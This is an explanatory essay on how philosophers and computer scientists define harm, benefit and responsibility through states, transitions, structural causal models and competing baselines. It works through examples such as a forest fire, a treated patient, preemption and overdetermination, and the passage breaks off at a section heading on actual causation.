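# Defining harm, benefit and responsibility as changes to the state of the world and its agents

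## How states, changes and causes are represented

Harm, benefit and responsibility are concepts for judging what actions do to people. Much of law and morality depends on the concept of harm. Doctors pledge to do no harm, John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets the state coerce people only to prevent harm to others, and a claimant in a negligence case has to show significant harm. But philosophers disagree about what harm is. One family of answers, which logicians and computer scientists have also taken up, starts from what an action changes. On this approach, someone harms you by making your condition worse, benefits you by making it better, and is responsible for an outcome because of the part their act played in the change that led to it.

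Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, call it an "attractive first thought" that harming somebody involves adversely affecting her well-being. It is hard to say exactly what "affecting" means. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. On the causal account, an event harms her if and only if it causes her to be in a bad state, though writers disagree about what "bad" means. Both accounts face serious counterexamples, and a few writers would rather give up the concept of harm. Stating either account exactly, or seeing where a counterexample applies, requires a way to describe the world, describe what an action does to it, and work out what would have happened otherwise.

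### States and transitions

A state is a full description of the world at a time, including the condition of each agent in it. The simplest way to write one down is to list the propositions that are true in it and treat all others as false. The list has to be consistent, since some propositions cannot be true together. In practice, model builders include only the propositions they think matter.

*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) combines states of this kind with STRIPS, a planning formalism that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971. An action in STRIPS consists of four sets of propositions: those that must be true before anyone can perform it, those that must be false, those it makes true and those it makes false. All other propositions keep their truth values. An action is therefore a transition, a rule that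 takes one state and returns another.

The state includes each agent's well-being, beliefs, preferences and options. Propositions can represent the first three ("Ann is in pain", "Ann believes the bridge is safe", "Ann wants to cross"). Ann's options are the actions whose preconditions hold in the current state, so they need no separate entry. An action can therefore take an option away from Ann by making one precondition false, even if it changes nothing else about her.

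A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes that are better for a person. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, write it $U(a, x, y)$, where $a$ is the action, $x$ the circumstances that the action cannot influence and $y$ the outcomes that it can. The function measures what is good for the person affected by the action. The agent who acts may have different goals and may know nothing about her preferences.

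This is enough to define a moral word as a class of transitions. Wyner and colleagues do so with a filter rather than a utility function. Their agent has two values, $Q$ and $P$ (such as privacy and law enforcement), and sets a minimum standard for each. The agent scores each proposition on both values and accepts it only if its scores meet both standards.

| Proposition | Score on Q (standard: 1) | Score on P (standard: 2) | Acceptable to the agent |
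|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 2 | 1 | no |
| $p_2$ | 2 | 2 | yes |
| $p_3$ | 3 | 2 | yes |
| $p_4$ | 1 | 3 | yes |

The world starts in the state $\{p_1, p_2\}$ and the agent wants $p_4$. He has three actions, written in the order must be true, must be false, made true, made false:

- $O_1 = \langle \{p_1, p_2\}, \{\}, \{p_3\}, \{p_1\} \rangle$
- $O_2 = \langle \{p_2\}, \{\}, \{p_3\}, \{\} \rangle$
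- $O_3 = \langle \{p_3\}, \{\}, \{p_4\}, \{\} \rangle$

He can reach the goal by $O_1$ then $O_3$, which ends in $\{p_2, p_3, p_4\}$, or by $O_2$ then $O_3$, which ends in $\{p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4\}$, where $p_1$, which he does not accept, is still true. A fourth action, $O_3' = \langle \{p_3\}, \{\}, \{p_1, p_4\}, \{\} \rangle$, would give an ordinary planner new routes to the goal. Wyner and colleagues bar this action because it brings about $p_1$, a result they call "immoral" (the quotation marks are theirs). When they coded the example in the programming language Prolog, the planner returned the same two plans with or without the extra action. An action is therefore "immoral" for this agent exactly when its made-true set contains something the agent does not accept.

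In this example, the rule sorts actions by the entries in their effect lists, and two actions can have different entries but change the same things. Suppose the agent has already performed $O_2$, so the state is $\{p_1, p_2, p_3\}$. $O_3$ and $O_3'$ then lead to the same state, because $p_1$ is already true, but the rule forbids only $O_3'$. Wyner and colleagues also offer a stricter rule, on which an action with an unacceptable proposition among its preconditions must make that proposition false. This rule can also treat actions differently when they make the same change. A version of $O_1$ that leaves $p_1$ in place fails it, while $O_2$ passes because $p_1$ is not among its preconditions, although both take $\{p_1, p_2\}$ to $\{p_1, p_2, p_3\}$. Such rules may be fine for a planner, but a definition of harm based on what an action changes has to compare states.

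An existing alternative, Action-based Alternating Transition Systems with values, attaches a moral label to the move from one state to another, marking it as promoting or demoting a value. Wyner and colleagues object that this leaves it unclear which proposition promoted the value. They add that the basic version cannot record that a value has reached a satisfactory level (one beer may promote happiness, but eight will not). An extended version adds mechanisms called maximisers and satisficers, but Wyner and colleagues consider these very complex and still find it problematic to express that a value need not rise further than necessary.

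### A causal model with three variables

A transition gives the state before an action and the state after it. Most definitions of harm also depend on how other events would have gone had the action been different. The usual tool for working this out is a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with an equation stating how its value depends on the others. Causal modelling goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*.

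The stock example is a forest fire, and *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) has a version with three variables. Let $L$ be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, let $D$ be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and let $F$ be 1 if there is a fire. Background factors outside the model settle $L$ and $D$; a particular setting of those factors is a context. Suppose the wood is so wet that it takes both sources of flame to light it. Then

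$$F = \min(L, D).$$

The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, in that the value on the right sets the variable on the left. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) points out that although lightning and a match make a fire, nobody would infer that if there had been a fire, lightning would have struck. The equation covers only the conditions that actually hold, so it is not a law of nature about matches.

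An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. In the context where lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match, $L = 1$, $D = 1$ and $F = \min(1, 1) = 1$. If an intervention sets $L$ to 0, the arsonist still drops the match, because $D$ does not depend on $L$, but $F = \min(0, 1) = 0$. This gives the counterfactual that if lightning had not struck, there would have been no fire. If an intervention instead sets $F$ to 0 (a helicopter drenches the forest), $L$ and $D$ both stay at 1, because neither depends on $F$.

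The fire therefore has a but-for dependence on the lightning: it would not have occurred without it. In the notation of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, where $\mathcal{M}$ is a model and $u$ a context, an outcome $\varphi$ depends in this way on $X = x$ when

$$(\mathcal{M}, u) \models X = x \wedge \varphi \quad \text{and} \quad (\mathcal{M}, u) \models [X \leftarrow x']\,\neg\varphi$$

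for some other value $x'$. In words, $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually hold, and $\varphi$ fails once an intervention sets $X$ to $x'$. If the equations contain no loops, which is the usual restriction, the context fixes the value of every variable and there is always exactly one answer. The wet forest passes the test for the match too, and *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) counts each of the two as a cause on its own. But-for dependence does not share the fire out between them.

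In the dry forest, either lightning or the arsonist's match is enough to start a fire, so $F = \max(L, D)$. With $L = D = 1$, the intervention $L \leftarrow 0$ gives $F = \max(0, 1) = 1$. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) applies the same intervention to both versions of the equation. With lightning ruled out, the wet forest cannot burn, and the dry forest burns if and only if the arsonist drops the match. When both events occur in the dry forest, the fire therefore depends on neither one alone, even though something caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that decades of discussion have cast doubt on every simple counterfactual analysis of causation. Definitions of actual causation, a broader relation than but-for dependence, exist largely to handle cases where one potential cause is a backup for another.

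A model's results also depend on what its builder included. If the model has no variable for lightning, no intervention can show that lightning is a cause. Beckers and colleagues don't see this as a problem. They think people who disagree about whether someone was harmed often have different causal structures in mind, and can't debate the question properly until they write those structures down.

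### Four choices in every definition

Beckers and colleagues add three things to a causal model so that it can express harm: an outcome variable $O$, a utility between 0 and 1 for each of its values, and a default utility, a level of well-being below which a caused outcome can count as harm. The counterfactual comparative account uses only the first two, and it comes to three conditions. The act $X = x$ harms a person if, for some alternative $x'$,

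1. $X = x$ and $O = o$ are what actually happens;
2. $O = o'$ would have happened had an intervention set $X$ to $x'$;
3. the utility of $o$ for her is lower than the utility of $o'$.

Suppose the forest has an owner whose utility is 1 if it stands and 0 if it burns. In the wet forest, the arsonist harms her because her utility is 0 and would have been 1 if the arsonist had not dropped the match. In the dry forest, her utility would have been 0 anyway, so dropping the match does not harm her. Many people will find this second conclusion hard to accept. Someone who dislikes it can try to change any of the four separate choices in the conditions.

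The modeler has to decide which features of the state count. Here $O$ records only the trees. If it recorded only the owner's money, and she had full insurance, she would be unharmed even in the wet forest. If it also recorded her plans for the land, she might have lost something that insurance doesn't cover. Beckers and colleagues deliberately put everything relevant into the single variable $O$, so that interventions apply to whole outcomes and never to one part with the rest held fixed.

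The baseline is the state to which the actual state is compared. Conditions 2 and 3 use the state that would have come about under a different act. If the baseline is instead the day before, the owner of the dry forest has gone from 1 to 0, so changing only the baseline makes her count as worse off. Other definitions fix the comparison in advance. Richens and colleagues use a default action, such as giving a placebo in a drug trial, and Beckers and colleagues use a default utility.

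Conditions 1 and 2 together link the act to the change through but-for dependence, which is why the second arsonist is not held responsible. Causal accounts of harm share a looser form, in which the event causes a state of affairs that is a harm for the person. Beckers and colleagues complain that the philosophers who use this form never define "causes" formally.

Johansson and Risberg doubt that the link is always causal. In one of their cases, the stimulation of a man's C-fibers doesn't cause anything, but it grounds his pain, meaning that he is in pain in virtue of it. They think the stimulation plainly harms him. They analyse harming someone as adversely affecting her well-being in any way, and they don't explain "affect" further. They concede that this is less informative than rival analyses. It does well on the cases, but it gives no way to compute harm because it leaves the reader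 to judge both the baseline and the link.

Valuation comes last, and it involves choosing both whose scale to use and what the scale measures. Beckers and colleagues note that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, one might prefer to use the parent's utilities rather than the child's. *Harm as negative prudential value* argues more generally that nobody can apply a comparative account of harm, which relies on the words "worse off", without some view of what being well off consists in, although defenders of such accounts present them as neutral between theories of well-being.

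From here on, an induced change is a difference between the state an action leads to and a comparison state, where the action accounts for the difference. The baseline determines the comparison state, and the link determines whether the action accounts for the difference. In the dry forest, there is a large change from the day before, but whether the match induced it is in dispute.

### Harmed states, harming events and kinds of harm

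The word "harm" can mean a condition someone is in or something that happens to them. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, argues that "being harmed" picks out an event. "Bob was harmed on his way to the store" describes something that happened to Bob, whereas "Bob was sad on his way to the store" describes his condition. In the terms used above, being badly off is a property of a state, and being harmed is a property of a transition.

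Two of Rabenberg's cases distinguish being in a bad state from being made worse off. In the first, you have recently lost your right arm, and a magician of limited skill gives you a new one that hurts when you raise it above your head and often falls asleep. The magician has put you in a bad state, but he has not harmed you, because you are better off than you were. In the second, a billionaire loses a thousand dollars. She remains extremely well off, but Rabenberg thinks she has suffered a slight harm. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who first proposed the case, thinks she has not. The first case is therefore the stronger evidence, and it is enough to show that ending up in a bad state does not make someone a victim of harm.

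*What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou 2024) distinguishes harming, which an event does, from suffering harm, which a person does, and leaves open whether suffering harm is a state or an event. *Harm as negative prudential value* treats being harmed as primary and harming, for most purposes, as causing someone to be harmed. Johansson and Risberg use the noun and the verb "harm" interchangeably, by analogy with "surprise", since an event surprises you if and only if it is a surprise to you.

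An event can also harm someone in one respect while benefiting them overall. Suppose your left hand is paralysed, and a drug cures it but paralyses your right little finger. Rabenberg holds that whoever gives you the drug benefits you greatly but also harms you. If a working left hand is worth, say, 10 and a working right little finger 1, you go from 1 to 10, a gain of 9 overall despite a loss of 1 in one respect. Philosophers call the loss a *pro tanto* harm and reserve "overall harm" for events that are worse on balance. A utility function that assigns one number to each complete outcome shows only the gain of 9. To represent the loss as well, the modeller has to score each respect separately, which requires a further decision about which features count.

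The last distinction, which much of the literature takes from the philosopher Ben Bradley, is between intrinsic and extrinsic harm. Pain is harmful in itself, while smoking and losing a job are harmful because of what they bring about, such as lung cancer in the case of smoking. In a causal model, the utility function records what is bad in itself, and the equations determine what leads to it. Johansson and Risberg explain why a counterfactual test suits only extrinsic harm. If a person would have been in even worse pain without a certain painful experience, the test classifies the experience as harmless, but no one believes that it was harmless in itself.

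These distinctions can be combined in different ways, and writers who offer a theory of "harm" may be defining different things. Bradley's requirements are for a theory of extrinsic, overall harm. Rabenberg thinks the ordinary word means intrinsic harm in some respect. Zhou reads the counterfactual account as a claim about harm in some respect, while the version that Richens and colleagues formalise is about being better or worse off "on balance". The case of the drug that paralyses a finger is a counterexample to "worse off overall" as a definition of harm in some respect, but not as a definition of overall harm.

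## What a person's state is compared with

A patient's well-being is 6 when she falls ill, on a scale where 0 is neutral and any state below 0 is bad in itself. Without treatment, she would fall to 2. Her doctor could give her standard care, which would leave her at 5, but he gives her a different treatment that leaves her at 4. People can agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether the treatment harmed her, because 4 is worse than her earlier state and the result of standard care, but better than neutral and the result of no treatment.

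### One patient, five baselines

The simplest option is a non-comparative account, on which a person suffers harm if and only if she is badly off. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, gives a reason to want such an account. Averting, preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more morally than providing comparable benefits, and often more than providing greater ones. This is puzzling if harm is a worsening and benefit an improvement, because the two are then symmetrical. It is less puzzling if harms are conditions that are bad in themselves. Our patient is at 4, so on this account she suffers no harm. If we subtract 5 from every number in the case, she goes from 1 to −1 and does suffer harm, although the gaps between the levels are unchanged.

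In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) objects to non-comparative accounts with the case of a professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. On a non-comparative account, she isn't harmed because she is still very intelligent, even though she has lost some of her intelligence. People can generally claim compensation for losing welfare, but not for merely failing to gain it. A non-comparativist has to base the professor's claim to compensation on something other than harm.

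*Harm as negative prudential value* offers a non-comparative account that can handle the professor's case. On this account, to be harmed is to undergo something that one disvalues from one's own perspective, as the professor presumably disvalues losing her IQ points. A vegan who enjoys a meal without knowing that it contains animal products is harmed, although her pleasure is good in itself. A surgeon who operates for a patient's good harms him if he refused the operation but not if he consented. But people often disvalue things because of how they compare with what they had or could have had, so comparisons can still affect whether someone is harmed on this account. Our patient, for example, may not mind being at 4 until she learns about standard care.

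The temporal or historical account compares a person's state after an event with her state before it. In the simple form of the account, an event harms her if and only if it leaves her worse off than before. The patient was at 6 and is now at 4, so on this account the treatment harms her by 2. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, thinks the account's biggest attraction is that it needs no counterfactuals, which have caused trouble for theories in other areas.

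The most popular baseline, used by the counterfactual comparative account, is the state the person would have been in had the event not occurred. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, explain the comparison in terms of possible worlds. They compare the actual world with the nearest world without the event, which matches the actual world until shortly before the event and obeys the same laws afterwards. The comparison is between the totals of everything intrinsically good or bad for the person in each world. The best argument for this baseline comes from medicine. As Immerman points out, researchers compare treated patients with untreated ones because a before-and-after comparison would mix up the effects of the treatment and the disease.

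For our patient, the counterfactual verdict depends on what the doctor would otherwise have done. If he would have done nothing, the baseline is 2 and the treatment benefits her by 2. If he would have given standard care, the baseline is 5 and the same treatment harms her by 1. Alastair Norcross rejects the counterfactual account in favour of one that makes harm relative to context, and concludes that, fundamentally, no acts really harm. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the counterfactual account against him and argues that in many cases a particular act certainly harms a particular person.

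On Immerman's own proposal, the worse than nothing account, an agent's act harms someone if and only if it leaves her worse off than if he had done nothing to her. The baseline is 2 whatever the doctor would otherwise have done, so the treatment benefits the patient by 2.

Private law instead compares the claimant's position with the one she would have been in without the wrong. If she is worse off, she has suffered a loss, for which courts award compensatory damages. *Loss Counterfactuals* (2026) observes that the law seems to use different counterfactuals for different claims, but argues that "what would have happened without the wrong" is and should be the rule, with exceptions where there is a normative justification. If giving the inferior treatment was negligent, and the doctor would otherwise have given standard care, the patient's loss is 1. If standard care was unavailable and the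 doctor did nothing wrong, there is no wrong to remove from the comparison, so the question of loss doesn't arise.

| Baseline | Compared with her actual level of 4 | Verdict on the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None (bad in itself) | threshold of 0 | no harm |
| Her earlier state | 6 | harm of 2 |
| Her earlier state, where the event must cause the fall | 6 | no harm, since the disease caused the fall |
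| Had the event not occurred | 2 or 5 | benefit of 2 or harm of 1 |
| Had the agent done nothing | 2 | benefit of 2 |
| Without the wrong | 5 | loss of 1, if the treatment was a wrong |

A similar test in moral philosophy shows why the legal test would not work as a general definition of harm. Under that test, an act harms someone if and only if it leaves her worse off than if the agent had done the moral minimum, meaning he had met his obligations and done no more. Immerman's counterexample is a parent who throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack his toddler. Nothing else would stop the dog, so throwing the rock is his duty. Since he did throw it, the dog is exactly as well off as it would have been had he done his duty, yet he clearly harmed it. If harm is measured only against what would have happened without the wrong, an act that was right can't count as harmful. This is less of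 a problem for a court, which has to decide what a wrongdoer owes.

### Why the earlier state needs a cause

In Immerman's version of the patient's case, a treatment slows a disease but doesn't stop it. The patient is worse off afterwards than before, so the simple historical account counts the treatment as a harm, although intuitively it was a benefit. The comparison attributes the whole change in her state to the treatment, including the decline caused by the disease.

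Unruh defends the earlier-state view only as an account of suffering harm. The patient suffers harm because she is worse off than she was, but whether her doctor harmed her depends on how his act relates to her condition. Zhou instead includes causation in the definition, so that an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off in some respect than she was before. According to Unruh, Perry's *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) also treats being worse off than before as necessary but not sufficient for harm.

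It matters what exactly the event has to cause. The patient's precise level does depend on the treatment, because without it she would be at 2. But she would be below 6 either way. Let $T$ be 1 if the doctor gives the treatment and 0 if he doesn't, and let $W$ be her resulting well-being. Then

$$W = 4 \text{ if } T = 1, \qquad W = 2 \text{ if } T = 0,$$

and $W < 6$ holds under both interventions. The fall therefore has no but-for dependence on the treatment. It does depend on the disease, since without the disease she would have stayed at 6.

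Zhou relies on common-sense causal judgments without committing to a theory of causation. He assumes only that simple counterfactual theories are false. His definition therefore doesn't depend on any one theory, but people who disagree about what caused what can't use it to settle who harmed whom.

Immerman thinks that causation alone can't fix the earlier-state view. Suppose a distracted driver is about to hit you, and a bystander pushes you out of the way, so that you fall and skin your knee. The push causes you to be worse off than you were a moment earlier, but all things considered it benefited you, because it saved your life. Zhou's definition is about harm in some respect, so he can accept that the push harmed you in respect of your knee. The benefit is harder for a historical view to explain. If benefiting mirrors harming, an event benefits you only if it causes you to be better off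 than before. The push didn't do that, so there is no benefit to weigh against the skinned knee. Similarly, the treatment saved our patient 2 points, but on the mirrored definition it didn't benefit her.

### Combining two baselines

Each of the baselines that avoid counterfactuals misses some harms. A person born with a painful condition has never been better off, so on the earlier-state view she suffers no harm. The professor who loses IQ points isn't badly off, so on the non-comparative view she suffers none either. Unruh combines the two views into a hybrid account. If $W$ is a person's level of welfare, $T$ a fixed threshold and $C$ a comparative baseline, she suffers harm if and only if

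$$W < T \quad \text{or} \quad W < C.$$

Unruh sets the threshold at the neutral level and the baseline at the earlier state. On this account, a person suffers harm if and only if she suffers ill-being or her well-being is lower than before. She enjoys a benefit if and only if she enjoys well-being or her ill-being is lower than before.

On this account, our patient is harmed because she has dropped from 6 to 4, but she also benefits because 4 is above neutral. Someone with a terrible toothache who takes a potion that removes most of the pain benefits because she has less ill-being than before, but she is also harmed because she still has some. Unruh accepts these double verdicts on the grounds that people have both kinds of intuition about harm.

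Unruh argues that in both kinds of harm, something adversely affects the person's actual welfare. Someone who only misses out on a benefit keeps the welfare she had, and is worse off only compared with a world that didn't come about. This shared feature is Unruh's reply to the possible objection that the account combines two definitions just to get the cases right.

Measuring harm is the harder problem. Unruh suggests that the severity of a loss depends at least on its size and how long it lasts. On a version she calls overly simple, someone whose well-being drops from 100 to 50 for ten years suffers a harm of 50 × 10 = 500. A referee answered with the case of Dora, who would have lived for a century at level 100. A potion drops her to 0 and then raises her by 1 each year until she dies at 100. Her losses against the starting level add up to 100 + 99 + … + 0 = 5050, and the well-being she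 enjoys along the way adds up to 0 + 1 + … + 100 = 5050. The two totals cancel, as if the potion had left her no worse off.

Unruh answers that we shouldn't add the two sums together, because they are relative to different baselines. In another example she uses to show this, Ann has dropped from 15 to 5, and Bob has always been at −5. Subtracting Ann's loss of 10 from her remaining 5 also gives −5, but it is very implausible that she and Bob are equally badly off. I find no way around this within the account. We can use it to measure how far someone has fallen and how well she is doing, but it gives no single figure for overall harm.

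Carlson, Johansson and Risberg question the order of explanation behind the hybrid account. According to Unruh's *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (2024), they argue that someone who wanted to know what kicking is would study kicking rather than start with a theory of the state of being kicked. Unruh replies that she wants two separate inquiries, one into which states are harms and one into which events do harm. The only link she insists on is that nobody can have harmed you if you have suffered no harm, just as nobody can have blinded you if you aren't blind.

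### Doing nothing, and doing two things at once

Immerman arrives at the worse-than-nothing account through three requirements. A baseline should hold external factors such as a disease constant, replace the act with something neutral, and allow that people sometimes have a duty to harm. The neutrality requirement addresses preemption, where the agent would otherwise have done something worse. An attacker who chokes his victim can't defend himself by pointing out that he nearly dismembered the victim instead, because the choking is compared with doing nothing.

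"Nothing" needs some interpretation. Two people in a room each use up a little of the other's oxygen, so strictly speaking almost everyone is always doing something to someone. Immerman leaves open whether "nothing" means "virtually nothing" or "nothing that harms or benefits", though the second reading would make the definition circular. He specifies that the inaction covers the same period as the act, and he extends the account to events that aren't actions, such as a branch falling on someone.

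In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg (2025) argue that the account fails when an agent does several things at once. Suppose Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song, and would have kicked him even if he hadn't sung. If the kick makes Brian worse off by 10 and the song makes him better off by 4, he ends up 6 below where he would have been had Alexander done nothing to him. The account then implies that the singing harmed Brian, which is absurd. It can also miss harms. Suppose our doctor carelessly chips the patient's tooth while treating her, and the chip makes her worse off by 1. She ends up at 3, still above the 2 she would have had if he had done nothing, so chipping the tooth doesn't count as harming her.

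Johansson and Risberg consider several repairs:

- The account could be about persons rather than acts, so that Alexander harms Brian if Brian is worse off than if Alexander had done nothing. But then the doctor doesn't harm the patient, even though he did something that harmed her.
- It could be about the agent's total effect. This may be true, but the total effect depends on what the individual acts did, and that is what a theory of harm was meant to explain.
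- The comparison could be with a world where Alexander neither sings nor does anything instead of singing. But he might be showing off his multitasking and have no interest in doing only one thing to Brian. Without the song or a substitute he wouldn't have kicked either, and the singing again counts as a harm.
- The comparison could be between doing only the act in question and doing nothing. But suppose someone injects two chemicals that give enormous pleasure together and enormous pain separately. Each injection would count as a harm, although the person who received both felt only pleasure.

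The counterfactual comparative account gets all these cases right because it removes one act and keeps the other acts that would have happened without it. Its weakness is that these may include something worse that the agent would have done instead. Immerman's baseline avoids this problem, but only by removing everything else the agent did to the person during that time.

### Temporary benefits, deaths and births

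Carlson, Johansson and Risberg also object to how the hybrid account treats benefits that wear off. Cesar is at 0 and will stay there unless he takes a pill. The pill would raise him to 10 for a while, then leave him at 1 permanently. He is never worse off than he would have been without it, so on the counterfactual account the pill only benefits him. On the earlier-state view, he suffers harm when he drops from 10 to 1. If the boost lasts one year and he lives for thirty years after it ends, multiplying size by duration gives a gain of 10 and a loss of 9 × 30 = 270.

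Unruh accepts that Cesar suffers harm when he drops, as he would if he had risen and fallen naturally. But she denies that the pill harms him, because it doesn't cause the drop, just as a painkiller doesn't cause the headache that returns when it wears off. This reply requires more than a but-for test of causation, because without the pill Cesar would never have been at 10 and so could not have fallen from it. Zhou's definition would also need a richer notion of cause here.

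As for the 270, Unruh suggests that Cesar should decide whether to take the pill by comparing his final level with his level beforehand, which gives a permanent gain of 1. But the earlier level works here only because it is also the level he would have had without the pill. If he had been about to recover to 3 on his own, a pill that left him at 1 would still look like an improvement on 0.

Death is the strongest case for the counterfactual account. Suppose the treatment kills our patient, who would have lived for ten more years, at level 2 if untreated and at level 5 with standard care. A comparison of whole lives puts her loss at 20 if she would otherwise have gone untreated, and at 50 if she would have had standard care. The worse than nothing account gives 20, and the legal test gives 50 if the doctor would otherwise have given standard care. On the earlier-state view, there is nothing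 to compare with her former level of 6, since a dead person has no level of well-being. For the same reason she isn't below 0, so she isn't harmed on the hybrid account either.

Unruh has several replies. She could concede that death isn't strictly a harm and say that it prevents benefits. People would still be inclined to call it a harm because killing is a grave wrong and people are entitled to their continued lives. She could follow Elizabeth Harman and count death as bad in itself. Or she could follow Judith Jarvis Thomson, who counts a person's prospects as part of how well off she is now, so that a flourishing life is already worse if it is about to end. This last reply keeps the comparison with an earlier state, but it relies on facts about what would happen if things went on as they are. The earlier-state view was attractive because it didn't need such facts.

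People who would not otherwise have existed are a problem for every comparative account. In one of Unruh's cases, Celia takes a medication before she gets pregnant, which causes her child Dylan to be born with a painful condition. On the earlier-state view, Dylan is not harmed, because he was never better off. On the counterfactual account, he is harmed if he himself would have been born healthy without the medication.

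Suppose the medication also delayed conception, so that without it Celia would have had a different child. The act that seems to harm Dylan is then also the reason he exists. This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit raised. Dylan would not have existed if Celia had not taken the medication, so there is no state he would have been in to compare with his actual one. The same problem arises if her act is compared with doing nothing or with doing whatever duty required. *Harm as negative prudential value* notes that some genetic conditions raise a similar difficulty. If a person's identity depends on his genetic make-up, anyone born without the condition would have been someone else.

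On the non-comparative and hybrid accounts, Dylan's pain can count as harm because it is bad in itself, whatever the alternative was. If his life is otherwise good, though, the pain harms him in one respect, and it doesn't follow that Celia made things worse for him overall.

### When nothing settles what would have happened

A baseline that depends on what would have happened requires a fact about what would have happened. Pitcovski and Peet start with a case where there may be no such fact. Ruth is driving in the woods and plans to toss a coin at the next junction. If it lands heads, she will turn right and very probably find treasure. If it lands tails, she will turn left and very probably be enslaved by a gang. She dies suddenly before she gets there. The worlds where she survives and tosses heads are as close to the actual one as those where she survives and tosses tails. If the rest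 of her life would be worth 5 after heads and −5 after tails, it is indeterminate whether her death harmed her. Pitcovski and Peet think a defender of the counterfactual account can accept this.

Physics could make the problem much more general. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the present state of the world fixes only the probabilities of what comes next. If you let go of a ball, there is a tiny chance that it will stay in the air. A world where this happens can match the actual world until the release and break no laws afterwards, so it is among the nearest worlds. On the standard view, a counterfactual is true only if it holds in all the nearest worlds, so "If I had let go of the ball, it would have fallen" is false.

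The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose someone dies at 20 after a life worth $X$. In three of the nearest worlds where she survives, her life is worth $X + 2$, $X + 4$ and $X + 6$. In a fourth, a freak quantum event damages the pain centre of her brain and her life is worth $X - 10$. Her death then harmed her by 2, 4 or 6, or benefited her by 10, and nothing determines which. Almost every event has outliers like this, so almost no event is determinately harmful or beneficial. This includes our patient's treatment, because in some of the nearest worlds without it her disease clears up by a fluke.

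One response is to ignore the freak worlds. Philosophers have proposed that one world is nearest as a matter of brute fact, that a counterfactual has to hold only in most of the nearest worlds, or that freak events make a world more distant. Pitcovski and Peet reply that sometimes the freak event is what actually happened. In one such case, a life is heading for a total value of −100. A process begins that would raise the total to 150, but an event $E$ stops the process. A bizarre quantum event, which could not have occurred without $E$, then adds 300, and the life ends up at 200.

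- The actual world, with $E$, is worth 200.
- The nearest world without $E$ is worth 150.
- Seen from that world, the nearest world with $E$ is worth −100, because the bizarre event is too unlikely to count.

So $E$ benefits the person by 200 − 150 = 50. But had $E$ not occurred, its absence would have benefited her by 150 − (−100) = 250. Its absence would have been more beneficial, even though she is better off with $E$. Pitcovski and Peet worry that someone who always chose the more beneficial option would sometimes end up worse off. They add that unlikely events do change lives, and give the example of South Africa's national lottery, which drew 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 in December 2020, when 20 people held winning tickets.

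They also consider treating "this harmed her" as true to a degree, set by the share of nearest worlds in which she would have been better off. This distinguishes toothache from a pleasant dinner, but the asymmetry returns because both conflicting claims about $E$ are true to a high degree. They tentatively favour giving up the counterfactual account, though they admit that no other account seems able to explain the harm of death. A less drastic response is to choose between options by comparing how well off each would leave the person, here 200 and 150, instead of comparing benefits measured from different worlds. This would keep the problem out of decisions, but the odd statements about benefit would remain.

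In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh argues that these accounts get most standard cases of harm wrong, because in most of them it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that the victim would not have been. He thinks objections from special cases have limited force. His argument also targets accounts in which the comparison removes a state of affairs the event caused, rather than the event itself. If he is right, the problem is not limited to cases involving quantum physics.

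The non-comparative and earlier-state baselines avoid this indeterminacy because they use only levels of well-being that the person actually has or had. The hybrid account avoids it for the same reason when the question is only whether someone suffers harm. But saying who or what harmed that person requires a causal link, and if causation itself depends on what would have happened otherwise, the indeterminacy returns. Zhou's decision not to adopt a simple counterfactual theory of causation is therefore important to his view.

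Immerman's baseline only partly removes the uncertainty about what would have happened. It specifies what the doctor does in the comparison, so there is no question of whether he would have given standard care, but how the disease would have developed is still uncertain. The legal test has the same problem, because what would have happened without the wrongful act can also be uncertain. Structural causal models avoid the problem by assumption, since their equations give every intervention exactly one result. Someone who doubts that the patient would have fallen to 2 has to write a different model or assign probabilities to several contexts.

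## Harm that would have happened anyway

The counterfactual comparative account can give the wrong answer even when everyone agrees about what would have happened. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. The account therefore implies that the heart attack that killed him was harmless.

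This is a case of preemption, in which one event causes an outcome that a second event would otherwise have caused. The second event can also be something the same person would have done. In Alastair Norcross's version, Knight chokes Phil, a philosopher, but would have dismembered him if he had not applied what he was taught in anger management. Phil's well-being might be 10 if Knight leaves him alone, 6 if Knight chokes him and 0 if Knight dismembers him. The account then counts the choking as a benefit of 6, because Phil would have been at 0 without it.

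In *Plural harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) discuss a case of overdetermination, where several events occur and each would have been enough for the outcome. X and Y, acting independently, shoot Z at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. If only one of them had fired, Z would still have died, so on the counterfactual account neither shot harmed him.

All three verdicts come from the but-for test, in which we remove one event, let everything else take its course, and check whether the person ends up better off. In these cases, something else takes the place of the event we remove.

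### What makes something an actual cause

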